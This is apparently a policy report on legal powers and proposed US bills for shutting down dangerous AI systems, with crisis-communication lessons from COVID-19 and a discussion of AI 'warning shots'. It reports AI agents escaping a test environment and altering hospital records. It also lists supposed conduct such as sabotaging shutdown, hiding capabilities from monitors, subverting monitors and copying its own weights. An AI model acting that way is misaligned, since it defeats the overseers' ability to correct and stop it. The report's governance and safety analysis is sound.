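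The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets a president prioritize defence contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, an official could order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous training run. The Institute for Law & AI calls that an unprecedentedly aggressive reading of the act and considers it unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during COVID-19 the government used the act to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to halt production. Congress must also keep renewing the act, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

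Two other parts of the act are more promising. One allows the government to demand information, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests. The other protects competitors from antitrust suits over agreements that the government has approved. Developers could use such an agreement to pause large training runs together, if they all wanted to.

Section 706 of the Communications Act is the closest thing to a legal shutdown power, but it covers communications networks rather than AI systems. After proclaiming a national emergency, the president can close radio stations and similar transmitters. Closing wire communication facilities, which would include most of the cables that carry the internet, requires a war or the threat of one. A president who used this power against an AI system would probably have to cut off everything else on the same network, disrupting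 hospitals and shops. People who doubted the danger would be especially likely to oppose that.

### Powers in Europe, Britain and China

Since August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has let the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can first evaluate the model and hold talks with the provider, and it can make any promises the provider offers in those talks binding. A provider that refuses a measure risks a fine.

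This is a sounder legal basis than the one Commerce used in June, and the reasons for an order would be easier to contest. But Article 93 sets no emergency timetable, and the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic months after the Hugging Face breach. The power to withdraw a model is also of little use against an unreleased prototype. National privacy regulators can act faster, as Italy's did against ChatGPT in 2023, but only over privacy violations.

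Britain's broadest power comes from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can make emergency regulations, including bans on particular activities, when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting health services or communications. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The act could plausibly support an order for an AI operator in Britain to shut down a system. It would be little use against a model on American servers, unless ministers ordered British networks to block it.

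China has fewer legal obstacles. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service if the provider commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council can approve temporary local limits on network communications during a major public-security incident. The country's planning for a loss of control over AI seems less advanced. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that a framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee recognises the danger and calls for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks.

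### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The bill before the US House of Representatives, by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, covers only the most expensive AI systems and the companies that earn large revenues from offering them to others. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

A covered company would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down completely. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

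Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

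The bill gives examples of the last kind, in which a system disobeys instructions in a setting that involves critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions, subverts a monitor, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

The Homeland Security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before determining that an incident had occurred. The Homeland Security secretary could then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, so an order would suspend a system without destroying it. Homeland Security would then check that the company had complied and report to Congress.

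The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its being issued. The bill sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for lifting it.

In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected chair of their caucus on 18 November, wants the outgoing Congress to pass it.

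### Would it have covered the incidents of 2026?

Lieu and Moran said their bill addressed the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the June order. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they complained that Commerce had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law". The text Lieu's office published is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so its drafters presumably did not have the breach in mind.

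The bill might not cover the breach. A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test. The model behind most of the attack was also unreleased, while the bill is aimed at systems that companies offer to others, as Broadband Breakfast points out. The government's lawyers could argue that the breach was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so an official who needed to stop a runaway system that afternoon could not be sure a court would agree that the bill applied.

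The bill fits the June case even less well. Researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards, which is a different problem from a model pursuing goals of its own. The government also acted on a fear of what might happen, whereas the bill requires the secretary to find that an incident has already occurred. One supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. But that phrase appears only in the bill's guidance on the tools companies should have ready, not in its clause on emergency orders.

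### Who would hold the switch?

Critics who otherwise agree on little fear that a president would misuse a shutdown power. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026), published by the conservative site Townhall, warned that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026), published a day after the bill's introduction, raised a different concern, that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power.

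The triggers are broad, though "on a whim" is an exaggeration. Only one of the four kinds of incident requires any harm. A coding agent that concealed a minor shortcut from its monitor would seem to qualify. The secretary would have to choose a proportionate response but would also judge what was proportionate, and the president appoints both the secretary and the director of CISA.

The government's treatment of Anthropic gives critics a concrete example. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. After the June order, the free-market R Street Institute objected in *The Fable Fiasco* to using export controls "selectively on a disfavored firm".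 The libertarian Cato Institute argued that if such restrictions were legal and necessary, the government should have applied them to other companies' models too. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened the government's case by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

None of this proves that the June order was retaliation. Officials had a report of a real flaw, and they lifted the controls within three weeks. But the history gave people who distrusted the administration good reason to suspect its motives, and officials could say little in response because the evidence was secret.

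Republicans have made the same complaint about a Democratic president. The Mercatus Center criticised President Biden for basing his AI reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, and an opinion article in The Hill accused his administration of "rampant abuse of emergency powers". The objection to unchecked power is less partisan than it looks at any one moment, because each party raises it when the other holds the White House.

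The bill's supporters reply that a statute is safer than improvisation. This is their best argument, because the June order showed that a president can already take a model offline with a secret letter. Under the bill, a company would at least have a definition to cite, a deadline for the secretary's answer and a specified court. Supporters also argue that controls build trust in the technology. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared them to brakes, which allow cars to go fast. That may persuade a developer, but it doesn't address the concerns of people who distrust the officials who would use the controls.

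Even the argument from June has a gap, because the bill does not stop a government from using export law again. An official could avoid the new procedure by sending another letter. The bill's main rival in the House, the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would partly close that route. It would make its own procedure the only way to suspend a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly provided otherwise. A government could still claim to be acting for a different reason, such as espionage.

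### What might reassure people who distrust the government

The two House bills make different choices about how to limit the power. The table describes them as introduced.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland Security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
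| Power to halt training | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days |
| Court review | Available from the start | Only after the first, provisional stage |

None of the polls on off switches tested these details, so their effect on public acceptance is a matter of judgement.

A narrow trigger would probably reassure people most because it limits what a hostile official can do, but it can also make the power useless. If officials must wait for 10 deaths, they will act too late. One answer is to set a modest threshold for slowing a system down for a few days and a much higher one for shutting it off. Maldonado proposes similar escalating steps for flaws like the one in Fable 5. The government would tell the company privately, give it a fixed time to repair the flaw, and then restrict the dangerous function or limit who could use the model.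 A shutdown would come last, unless there was a credible risk of catastrophe. That exception is essential because an AI agent that was already spreading between networks would keep spreading during the repair period.

Independent findings would help with a problem seen in June, when the public had two incompatible accounts and no independent body to judge between them. A few days before the order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against political favouritism. Neither bill requires an outside body to confirm the danger. Requiring confirmation first could delay an urgent order by hours, but a technical panel could publish its view within a week after the order. Maldonado also wants a standard scale for rating how serious a flaw is, like the one security researchers use for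 software. This would make it harder for officials to call a flaw severe in one company's model and trivial in another's.

During the pandemic, people complained that one official could keep extending an order alone. An automatic expiry date would address that complaint. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point than the AI Kill Switch Act, though the same secretary could renew an order just by making a new finding. The FRONTIER Act would also require each order to state what the developer must do to end it, as Italy's regulator did with ChatGPT.

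Court review matters less if nobody is willing to sue. A developer that needs government contracts and export licences may prefer to negotiate, and in June a customer, rather than the developer, went to court. The AI Kill Switch Act mentions a right of review only for the company under the order. Giving major customers the same right would make it harder for a developer to give up court review in negotiations, but it would also lead to more lawsuits during an emergency. The FRONTIER Act offers a weaker check, because for up to 45 days a developer could get only a hearing before an officer the commerce secretary chose.

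Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the June order provided compensation. Section 706, by contrast, provides for just compensation when the government takes control of a communications facility. Paying a developer whose system had caused a disaster would be hard to defend, and voters in 2008 hated a rescue that seemed to reward the culprits. Helping customers pay for a backup would be easier to justify. According to Maldonado, British legislators noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline. These users had no part in the dispute and could not vote in the country that caused their loss.

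### Beyond the reach of an order

A shutdown order works on a model that its developer hosts, but not on copies that people have already downloaded. Export law does little about those copies because it generally doesn't cover software that anyone can freely obtain. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials consider how developers make weights available when officials update the Act's definitions, but it would not let them recall the copies.

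The government therefore needs to act on an open model before its release, and Maldonado would have any required safety tests done then. She would also require the government to show, before restricting an American model, that people could not get the same capability from an open or foreign one. If they could, the restriction would drive users towards models that no American authority can repair or monitor. This requirement suits misuse better than loss of control, because a runaway system is worth stopping even if others are equally capable.

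The worst case for any of these laws is a system that has copied its own weights to computers its developer does not control, because it would keep running there even if the developer fully obeyed an order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a model's unauthorised access to its own weights is grounds for an order, which could come early enough to prevent a copy from getting out.

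## What should an incident plan say to a divided public, and who should say it?

An official who orders an AI shutdown also has to explain it, often before anyone knows exactly what went wrong. An incident response plan sets out who decides, who acts and who informs the public. Experiments from the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that people respond better when the explanation comes from experts or from both political parties together, and when it acknowledges drawbacks and uncertainty. The proposals for AI emergencies, however, concentrate on finding and containing a dangerous system.

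### The standard advice

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) trains officials with a manual called *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*. ASSET's *Crisis and emergency risk communication (CERC)*, a summary from a European project on epidemics, explains the manual's six principles. Officials should speak early, because people often keep preferring the first source they hear. They should be accurate, which includes saying what they don't know and how they are trying to find out. They should also be honest, acknowledge people's suffering, and treat them with respect. Finally, they should give people something useful to do, which calms anxiety and restores a sense of control.

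CDC's *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication*, a checklist for the same training, warns against too much reassurance and recommends telling people what to expect next. In other guidance, the CDC tells officials not to promise anything that isn't certain, such as a vaccine whose supply nobody has confirmed. After an AI shutdown, officials would be tempted to promise a date for the service's return.

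Speaking early can make it harder to be accurate, but an official can announce an incident without knowing its cause. Hugging Face did this in July 2026, five days before the public learned that the AI agents in its systems were OpenAI's. In June, the government had kept its order secret, and Anthropic spoke first.

Giving people something to do is harder when a company has already switched the model off. Officials could still tell businesses how to move to a backup and tell everyone else that they don't need to do anything.

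### Politicians, experts or both parties together

Flores, Cole and colleagues, in *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, tested how much support for a plan depends on who proposes it. In August 2020 they asked 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States to rate a plan for managing the pandemic from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). They told each person, at random, that the plan came from liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of the two, or experts such as those at the World Health Organization.

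| Who proposed the plan | Average support |
|---|---|
| The respondent's own side | 1.00 |
| Experts | 0.99 |
| Both sides together | 0.93 |
| The other side | 0.66 |

People rated a plan about a third of a point lower when it came from the other side, but plans from experts and coalitions were rated about as highly as plans from people's own politicians. The pattern also appeared outside the United States and was strongest in Sweden and Italy, but in Britain the proposer's party made almost no difference.

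A third of a point is small on a six-point range, and the plan's content mattered more. A plan that put public health first, with an 18-month lockdown, averaged 1.26, while a milder plan that emphasised the economy averaged 0.49. A good messenger probably can't win support for a measure that people dislike.

The messenger mattered much more in a follow-up experiment with 2,463 of the Americans, which ran from 30 October to 15 November 2020, around the presidential election. The proposals were about sharing vaccines with other countries, and they came from Joe Biden and Democratic policymakers, Donald Trump and Republican policymakers, a coalition, or experts. Democrats rated the proposals 1.13 when they came from Biden's side and −0.15 when they came from Trump's. Republicans rated them 1.36 when they came from Trump's side and −0.05 when they came from Biden's. In both parties, clear support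 became slight opposition when the proposals came from the other side. People could react similarly to an AI shutdown that a president announced during a campaign.

These experiments measured approval of proposals, so they can't show whether anyone would obey an order. Participants also heard from only one source, whereas in a real emergency the other side would reply within hours. And participants already trusted and liked the experts more than they did their own side's politicians. AI experts might not have that advantage, since many of them work for developers or have campaigned on AI risk. Flores and colleagues warn that experts lose their broad credibility when they become politicised, and note that this had begun to happen among conservatives.

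An expert briefing might reduce the partisan reaction without removing it, because everyone will know that the president signed the order. Support from leaders of both parties would be more convincing because it would leave partisans without an obvious opponent. A plan can arrange for those leaders to see the evidence early, but it can't make them agree.

### Is it wise to admit the drawbacks?

Officials who want immediate cooperation have a reason to play down the costs of emergency measures. Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested that strategy on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* (2021). Participants read a description of a vaccine that was openly negative, openly positive or vaguely reassuring. The openly negative description made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of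 the health authorities. The vague one lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories, without making people more willing to be vaccinated.

Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, a summary of the research, goes further and reports that vagueness reduced acceptance. It also quotes Michael Bang Petersen's view that hesitancy after an honest warning is "reason-based", so officials can still answer it with arguments. That is plausible, but the experiments did not include any such conversation.

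In an AI emergency, being open about a measure's downsides is riskier when the public has to carry it out. If a company suspends a model on its own servers, the shutdown doesn't depend on users' agreement, so officials risk little by admitting that it will hurt. If the government asks households to delete an AI agent, a warning that they may lose files could persuade some of them to keep it. Officials should give the warning anyway, because people will find out about the lost files, and the government may need their trust for the next request.

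Openness may also help with sceptics, whom a divided country most needs to reach. In an April 2021 trial described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, British adults rated two messages about COVID-19 vaccines, one meant to persuade and one meant to present the evidence in a balanced way. People with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccines found the balanced message slightly more trustworthy. A second study found similar results for messages about nuclear power, which is closer to AI because people have to judge an unfamiliar industrial danger.

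### How to express doubt

Admitting uncertainty helps mainly when the news later gets worse. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a small British trial in which a government representative described a vaccine's effectiveness to 328 adults, either with certainty or with caveats. Everyone then read conflicting information. Those given the certain version lost more trust in the government, and their intention to get vaccinated fell further, by a modest margin of about a third of a standard deviation.

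Stedtnitz and colleagues found something similar in a larger experiment, with 2,165 people, in December 2020. Giving a range instead of a single figure for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not make people less willing to take it. When the results turned out worse than expected but still within the range, those who had seen the range lost less confidence. An official who expects a suspension to last two weeks would therefore do better to say "between one and six weeks", if that is the honest range. A narrow range chosen to sound reassuring would not protect confidence if the suspension lasted longer.

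Officials can also mislead people by stressing uncertainty. Under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the CDC changed its message on vaccines and autism to emphasise that nobody could rule out a link, although research had found none, according to the University of Erfurt. In a study of 2,989 American adults, those who read the new message were less willing to be vaccinated and thought side effects more likely, LISAvienna reports. Robert Böhm, who led the study, recommends that officials always put uncertainty in the context of the wider evidence and add a clear recommendation.

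After an AI incident, it would be more useful for officials to say which explanations investigators are considering, which they think likely, and what people should do until the investigators know more than to say only that nobody can rule out a catastrophe. That warning would be true after almost any AI incident. It would alarm some people and strike others as hype, and neither group would know what to do.

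The evidence on AI messages also favours concrete dangers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about human extinction performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children performed best. Some of the researchers work for a campaigning organisation, and they wanted to know what would mobilise people rather than what would make them accept an order. But the Engagious focus groups also responded better to a description of the Hugging Face breach than to executives' warnings of catastrophe. If a system has altered patients' records at four hospitals, officials should start by telling the public that.

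### The mask advice of 2020

On 29 February 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to "STOP BUYING MASKS!" Officials were worried about a shortage, but Adams stated as fact that masks did not protect the general public. In the same message, he wrote that health workers needed them to care for the sick. Readers could reasonably wonder why masks would work for nurses but not for them.

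On 3 April, the CDC recommended that everyone wear a cloth face covering in public places where distancing was difficult, because evidence had grown that people without symptoms could spread the virus. When President Trump announced the advice, he said of wearing a mask himself, "I don't think I'm going to be doing it."

The first message broke several of the CDC's own rules. It presented an open question as settled and didn't say that the advice might change. A better version would have been: "We don't yet know how well masks protect the public. Hospitals are running short, so please leave medical masks for their staff. We may change this advice as we learn more." The April announcement would then not have contradicted the first message, because the public would have been told that the advice might change.

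The damage from the reversal is harder to judge. By the end of April, large majorities in both parties said they wore masks. Republicans and Democrats heard the same reversal, so it can't by itself explain why Republicans later relaxed sooner. Trump's remark is a more likely cause of the partisan gap. The reversal may still have reduced trust in officials somewhat, as in the trial by Batteux and colleagues, and it gave sceptics an example they could quote for years.

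A government could easily repeat the mistake with AI by announcing on the first day that only one company's model is dangerous. If investigators then found the same flaw in a rival's model, officials would have to widen the order, and people who already suspected a vendetta would have new evidence for it. It would be safer to say, "We have found this flaw in one model and are testing others."

### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

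Officials may hesitate to order a shutdown because they fear that if the danger turns out to be small, people won't believe the next warning. Research on storms only partly supports this fear. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied almost two decades of American tornadoes and found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths. People in those areas may have stopped taking shelter, but casualty figures don't directly show how people responded.

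Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, however, found that earlier false alarms about hurricanes had little influence on whether people evacuated. They surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two storms in 1996. The results may differ because tornado warnings are frequent and leave only minutes to think, while a hurricane approaches for days and people can follow the forecasts themselves.

Shutdowns of AI systems would probably be rare, as hurricane evacuations are, so people are unlikely to grow used to them and respond less. But each one would disrupt people's lives much more than half an hour in a basement does, and politicians could use a false alarm to discredit the agency responsible. A bigger difficulty is that a successful shutdown can look just like a false alarm. Everyone can see when a hurricane has turned out to sea, but if officials stop an AI system before it does any damage,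 the public sees only the disruption. The government would need to publish evidence of what the system had been doing, or independent experts would have to confirm it.

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and it took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. The agency had not prepared for a false alert. Whoever drafts the announcement of an AI shutdown should therefore also draft the message that cancels it.

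### What the existing plans provide

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a humanitarian worker, asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency, and who would speak to the public "when false messages flood their feeds". A plan for a divided country must also cover when to brief the opposition and how to handle disagreement over whether the model, its operator or an outside attacker caused the incident.

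One of the main studies of the subject, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends a shared definition, mandatory reporting, regular exercises, and fast, flexible ways to contain a system. An agreed threshold would also help persuade sceptics, because an official could show that an emergency order followed a rule written before anyone knew which company it would affect. But the study's main recommendations are for developers and officials, and none is about informing the public or the opposition.

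RAND also runs exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis (RAND). Adding the roles of an opposition leader and a hostile broadcaster would test whether the recommended response could withstand political and media attacks on its first evening.

In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wants legislation to let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models in a crisis. It also wants the government to regularly test a "whole of society" response with leading companies, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary. These tests would be a good time to rehearse public announcements. The power to demand information would help investigators establish the cause of an incident, but ministers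 would still be judging the incident after taking a side.

Other proposals concentrate on speed and containment. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the work into response (containing and neutralising the system) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions). *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, compared with 15 days in the AI Kill Switch Act, and would give the agency authority to gather the facts. Officials could still hear of an incident a full day after the developer discovered it, so any plan for the first hour also needs a direct line to each large developer.

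The US government's closest equivalent is the 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which treats public warnings and the attribution of attacks as capabilities that responders need. As Matthews reports in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, the government published a draft update in December 2024 with a six-step severity scale, from white (an unconfirmed or insignificant incident) to black (an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives). A similar public scale for AI could quickly show people how serious an incident was. But investigators of a cyberattack usually look for a human culprit, while people might disagree about whether an AI incident had one.

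The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, argues that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan covers an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The federal cyber plan would probably apply if AI agents attacked a power grid, but it would be less useful if a developer found, before any attack, that its new model could help people make a biological weapon.

The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026 that the British government's AI risk register includes loss of control. But the public National Risk Register treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a category for medium- and long-term challenges. That category suits gradual job losses better than a system that must be taken offline within hours. Britain can reach people quickly through Emergency Alerts, which go to mobile phones in an affected area and are included in the UK Government's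 2025 Resilience Action Plan. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*.

Another British report, described in Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026), proposes that chatbots spread accurate information in a crisis and show prominent warnings when users ask about unfolding events. That might work after a terrorist attack, but in an AI emergency the most popular chatbot could be offline or be the system under suspicion, so the government would need channels that don't depend on AI.

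*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at AI companies were making their own plans for the aftermath of a major incident. *OpenAI, Anthropic prepare for public backlash after catastrophic AI event* (The News International, 2026) reports that executives at those two companies are privately working through scenarios for a public and political backlash, and that AI leaders consider a major incident inevitable within six to twelve months. A government should therefore assume that the developer will have a statement ready that protects the developer.

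The United States and Britain already have ways to brief the opposition in secret. American presidents can share the most sensitive intelligence with the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each chamber of Congress and on the two intelligence committees. British prime ministers can confidentially brief opposition leaders who are members of the Privy Council. An AI incident plan could name these channels and set a deadline for using them.

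### The first hour, day and week

The sequence below assumes that the government has ordered one developer to suspend a widely used system. No study has tested the sequence as a whole.

| When | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Cut the system off, then announce it | Judgement |
| First hour | Call the leaders of the other party before the announcement | Judgement |
| First hour | Name the system, say what it did, tell users what to do, and give the time of the next update | Crisis practice, as in the CDC checklist |
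| First hour | Say what nobody knows yet, and that the advice may change | Experiments by Batteux and colleagues and Stedtnitz |
| First day | Have technical experts lead the briefing, with leaders of both parties if they agree | Experiments by Flores and colleagues |
| First day | Admit what the shutdown will cost and who will bear it | Experiments by Petersen and colleagues |
| First day | Publish the order, its legal basis, its expiry date and what would end it | Judgement, informed by Italy's ChatGPT order |
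| First week | Publish independent findings on the cause, including any dissent | Judgement |
| First week | Correct earlier mistakes openly and explain what changed | Judgement, informed by the mask reversal |
| First week | End, narrow or renew the order, and give reasons | Judgement, informed by how quickly goodwill fades |

Officials have to take the system offline before they announce the incident, because AI agents with internet access could read the news. If the danger had already spread to people's own devices, officials would have to accept the risk that agents would read the announcement, since they couldn't ask the public for help without saying why.

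A first statement could be as short as this:

> At 3 p.m. the government ordered the developer to suspend this system after it changed records at four hospitals. We don't yet know whether it acted on someone's instructions. If you use it at work, switch to your backup. You don't need to do anything at home. Our next update is at 5 p.m., and this advice may change.

The statement blames nobody, so the government has less to retract. It also leaves out the president's name, though this would make little difference if the president were already posting about the incident, which no plan can prevent. The agency can at least publish its own account first and avoid repeating the president's claims about motives or culprits until it has evidence for them.

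Publishing the order on the first day could compromise security if it included details of a flaw that others might exploit, but officials can usually leave those details out. For example, they could have released the June letter's legal grounds and conditions without describing how researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards. Officials could give the technical evidence to the opposition's leaders and an independent panel, whose members would then say publicly whether it justified the order.

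Both parties would need to have accepted the panel's members before the incident, because a president who chose them afterwards would seem to be choosing its findings. The panel might disagree with the government. If it found after five days that the danger had been minor, officials would have to lift the order and say so. That would be embarrassing, but it would make their next warning easier to believe. A panel that could only confirm the government's account would reassure few of the people who already distrusted the government.

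## Can a warning shot change policy when the public is split?

An incident plan covers the first hours and weeks, but many people who worry about AI hope an incident would frighten governments into adopting lasting rules they have so far resisted. Some past disasters had that effect, mostly where an institution and a remedy were ready beforehand. The Hugging Face breach met several of the conditions for an effective warning shot, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law in response.

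### From incident to law

The hope that a warning shot will change policy depends on five steps. An AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. People attribute the event to AI. Concern rises until politicians can't ignore it. Legislators adopt a policy that somebody prepared beforehand, and the policy survives after news coverage fades. If each step had a 70% chance of succeeding, all five would succeed only about 17% of the time. The 70% is invented, but the calculation shows how someone who finds every step plausible can still be too confident about the outcome.

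For decades, political scientists have studied what they call focusing events, which are sudden, harmful events that put a problem on the political agenda. Thomas Birkland, who developed the theory in the 1990s, compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By his definition, such events are rare, and the public learns of them at about the same time as policymakers, so officials have little chance to manage the news. An event that only reveals the possibility of greater harm can also count, so a near miss could qualify.

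Birkland found that organised groups fight over what a focusing event means. Groups that want change try to draw more people into the argument, while groups that benefit from the existing rules try to contain it. The latter had no hope of containing it after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989, because the culprit was obvious and television showed the dying birds. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill, with no votes against the final version.

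John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why attention alone is rarely enough to change policy. Kingdon described three mostly separate streams: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists work on, and politics, which includes the public mood and who holds office. Major change becomes possible when the three come together in a "policy window", which is usually brief, and somebody is ready to push a proposal through. A disaster makes people notice a problem, but it doesn't produce a workable bill, and it may not change the mind of a president who opposes one.

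### Does it take a disaster?

People who want to halt frontier development are among the most sceptical about warning shots. Some list eight conditions an event would have to meet to prompt an adequate response, and they think it quite plausible that no event will do so. The conditions are in tension because an incident small enough to leave time for a response may frighten nobody, while a catastrophe could leave a society too busy with the damage to regulate its cause. These advocates therefore want governments to act on the evidence they already have.

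Some campaigners for a pause add that the public won't automatically know what caused an incident. Suppose an AI system that controls hospital equipment killed several thousand intensive-care patients. The news would come out one hospital at a time, and one hospital might blame a power cut while another blamed a faulty update. Lawyers would look for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators identified the AI system as the cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. The campaigners conclude that the public needs a general understanding of AI's dangers beforehand, so that people can recognise an incident nobody predicted. They also find it callous to hope for a disaster.

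The Engagious focus groups support half of that argument. Most participants had not understood the breach on their own, but a short script explaining it alarmed many of them weeks later. The explanation can therefore come after the incident, at least if people hear it before party leaders offer their own.

Others think policy can change without a disaster. They argue that politicians could often wait for a first catastrophe because it would kill other people, but a loss of control over AI might kill the politicians too. On this view, a politician who understood the danger would treat it like the threat of war. Events in 2026 partly support this, since large majorities wanted stricter control of AI before the breach, and rival chief executives called for a slowdown although nobody had died.

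For a warning shot to change policy, politicians have to believe the danger is real. House speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the industry's warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Even politicians who believe the danger is real may not agree on what to do. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both understood what nuclear weapons could do and said they wanted to abolish them, but they couldn't agree on terms.

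ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a more modest precedent for change without a disaster. Several governments founded AI safety institutes within about a year, and the EU added rules for general-purpose models to its AI Act. The international summit Britain hosted in 2023 produced only a non-binding declaration.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any useful warning would have to come from a system much weaker than a superintelligence, because a superintelligent AI that turned against people would leave nobody able to learn from it. Companies could then blame the incident on that weakness. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping to make a bioweapon, for example, its developer might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

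People can also interpret a near miss in opposite ways, either as a narrow escape or as proof that the safeguards worked or that the danger was exaggerated. Some critics therefore regard "warning shot" as a conclusion people draw about an event, and one that people who already doubt the danger are unlikely to draw.

### Did COVID-19 leave the world less prepared?

The same supplement uses COVID-19 as its main example of a wasted warning. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts worried about laboratory accidents in gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or deadlier. Scientists still dispute whether such an accident started the pandemic. The supplement argues that even a small chance that one did should have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments, especially since few researchers do them. Yet in August 2025 the work was still largely unrestricted worldwide,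 and the supplement suggests that a ban may have become harder because the subject is now political.

COVID-19 was arguably a poor test of whether a warning can change policy, because nobody established its cause, and most successful warnings have had a known one. Preparation also improved in some ways. Scientists learned to produce vaccines much faster, and in 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted a binding agreement on pandemics. However, the agreement took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

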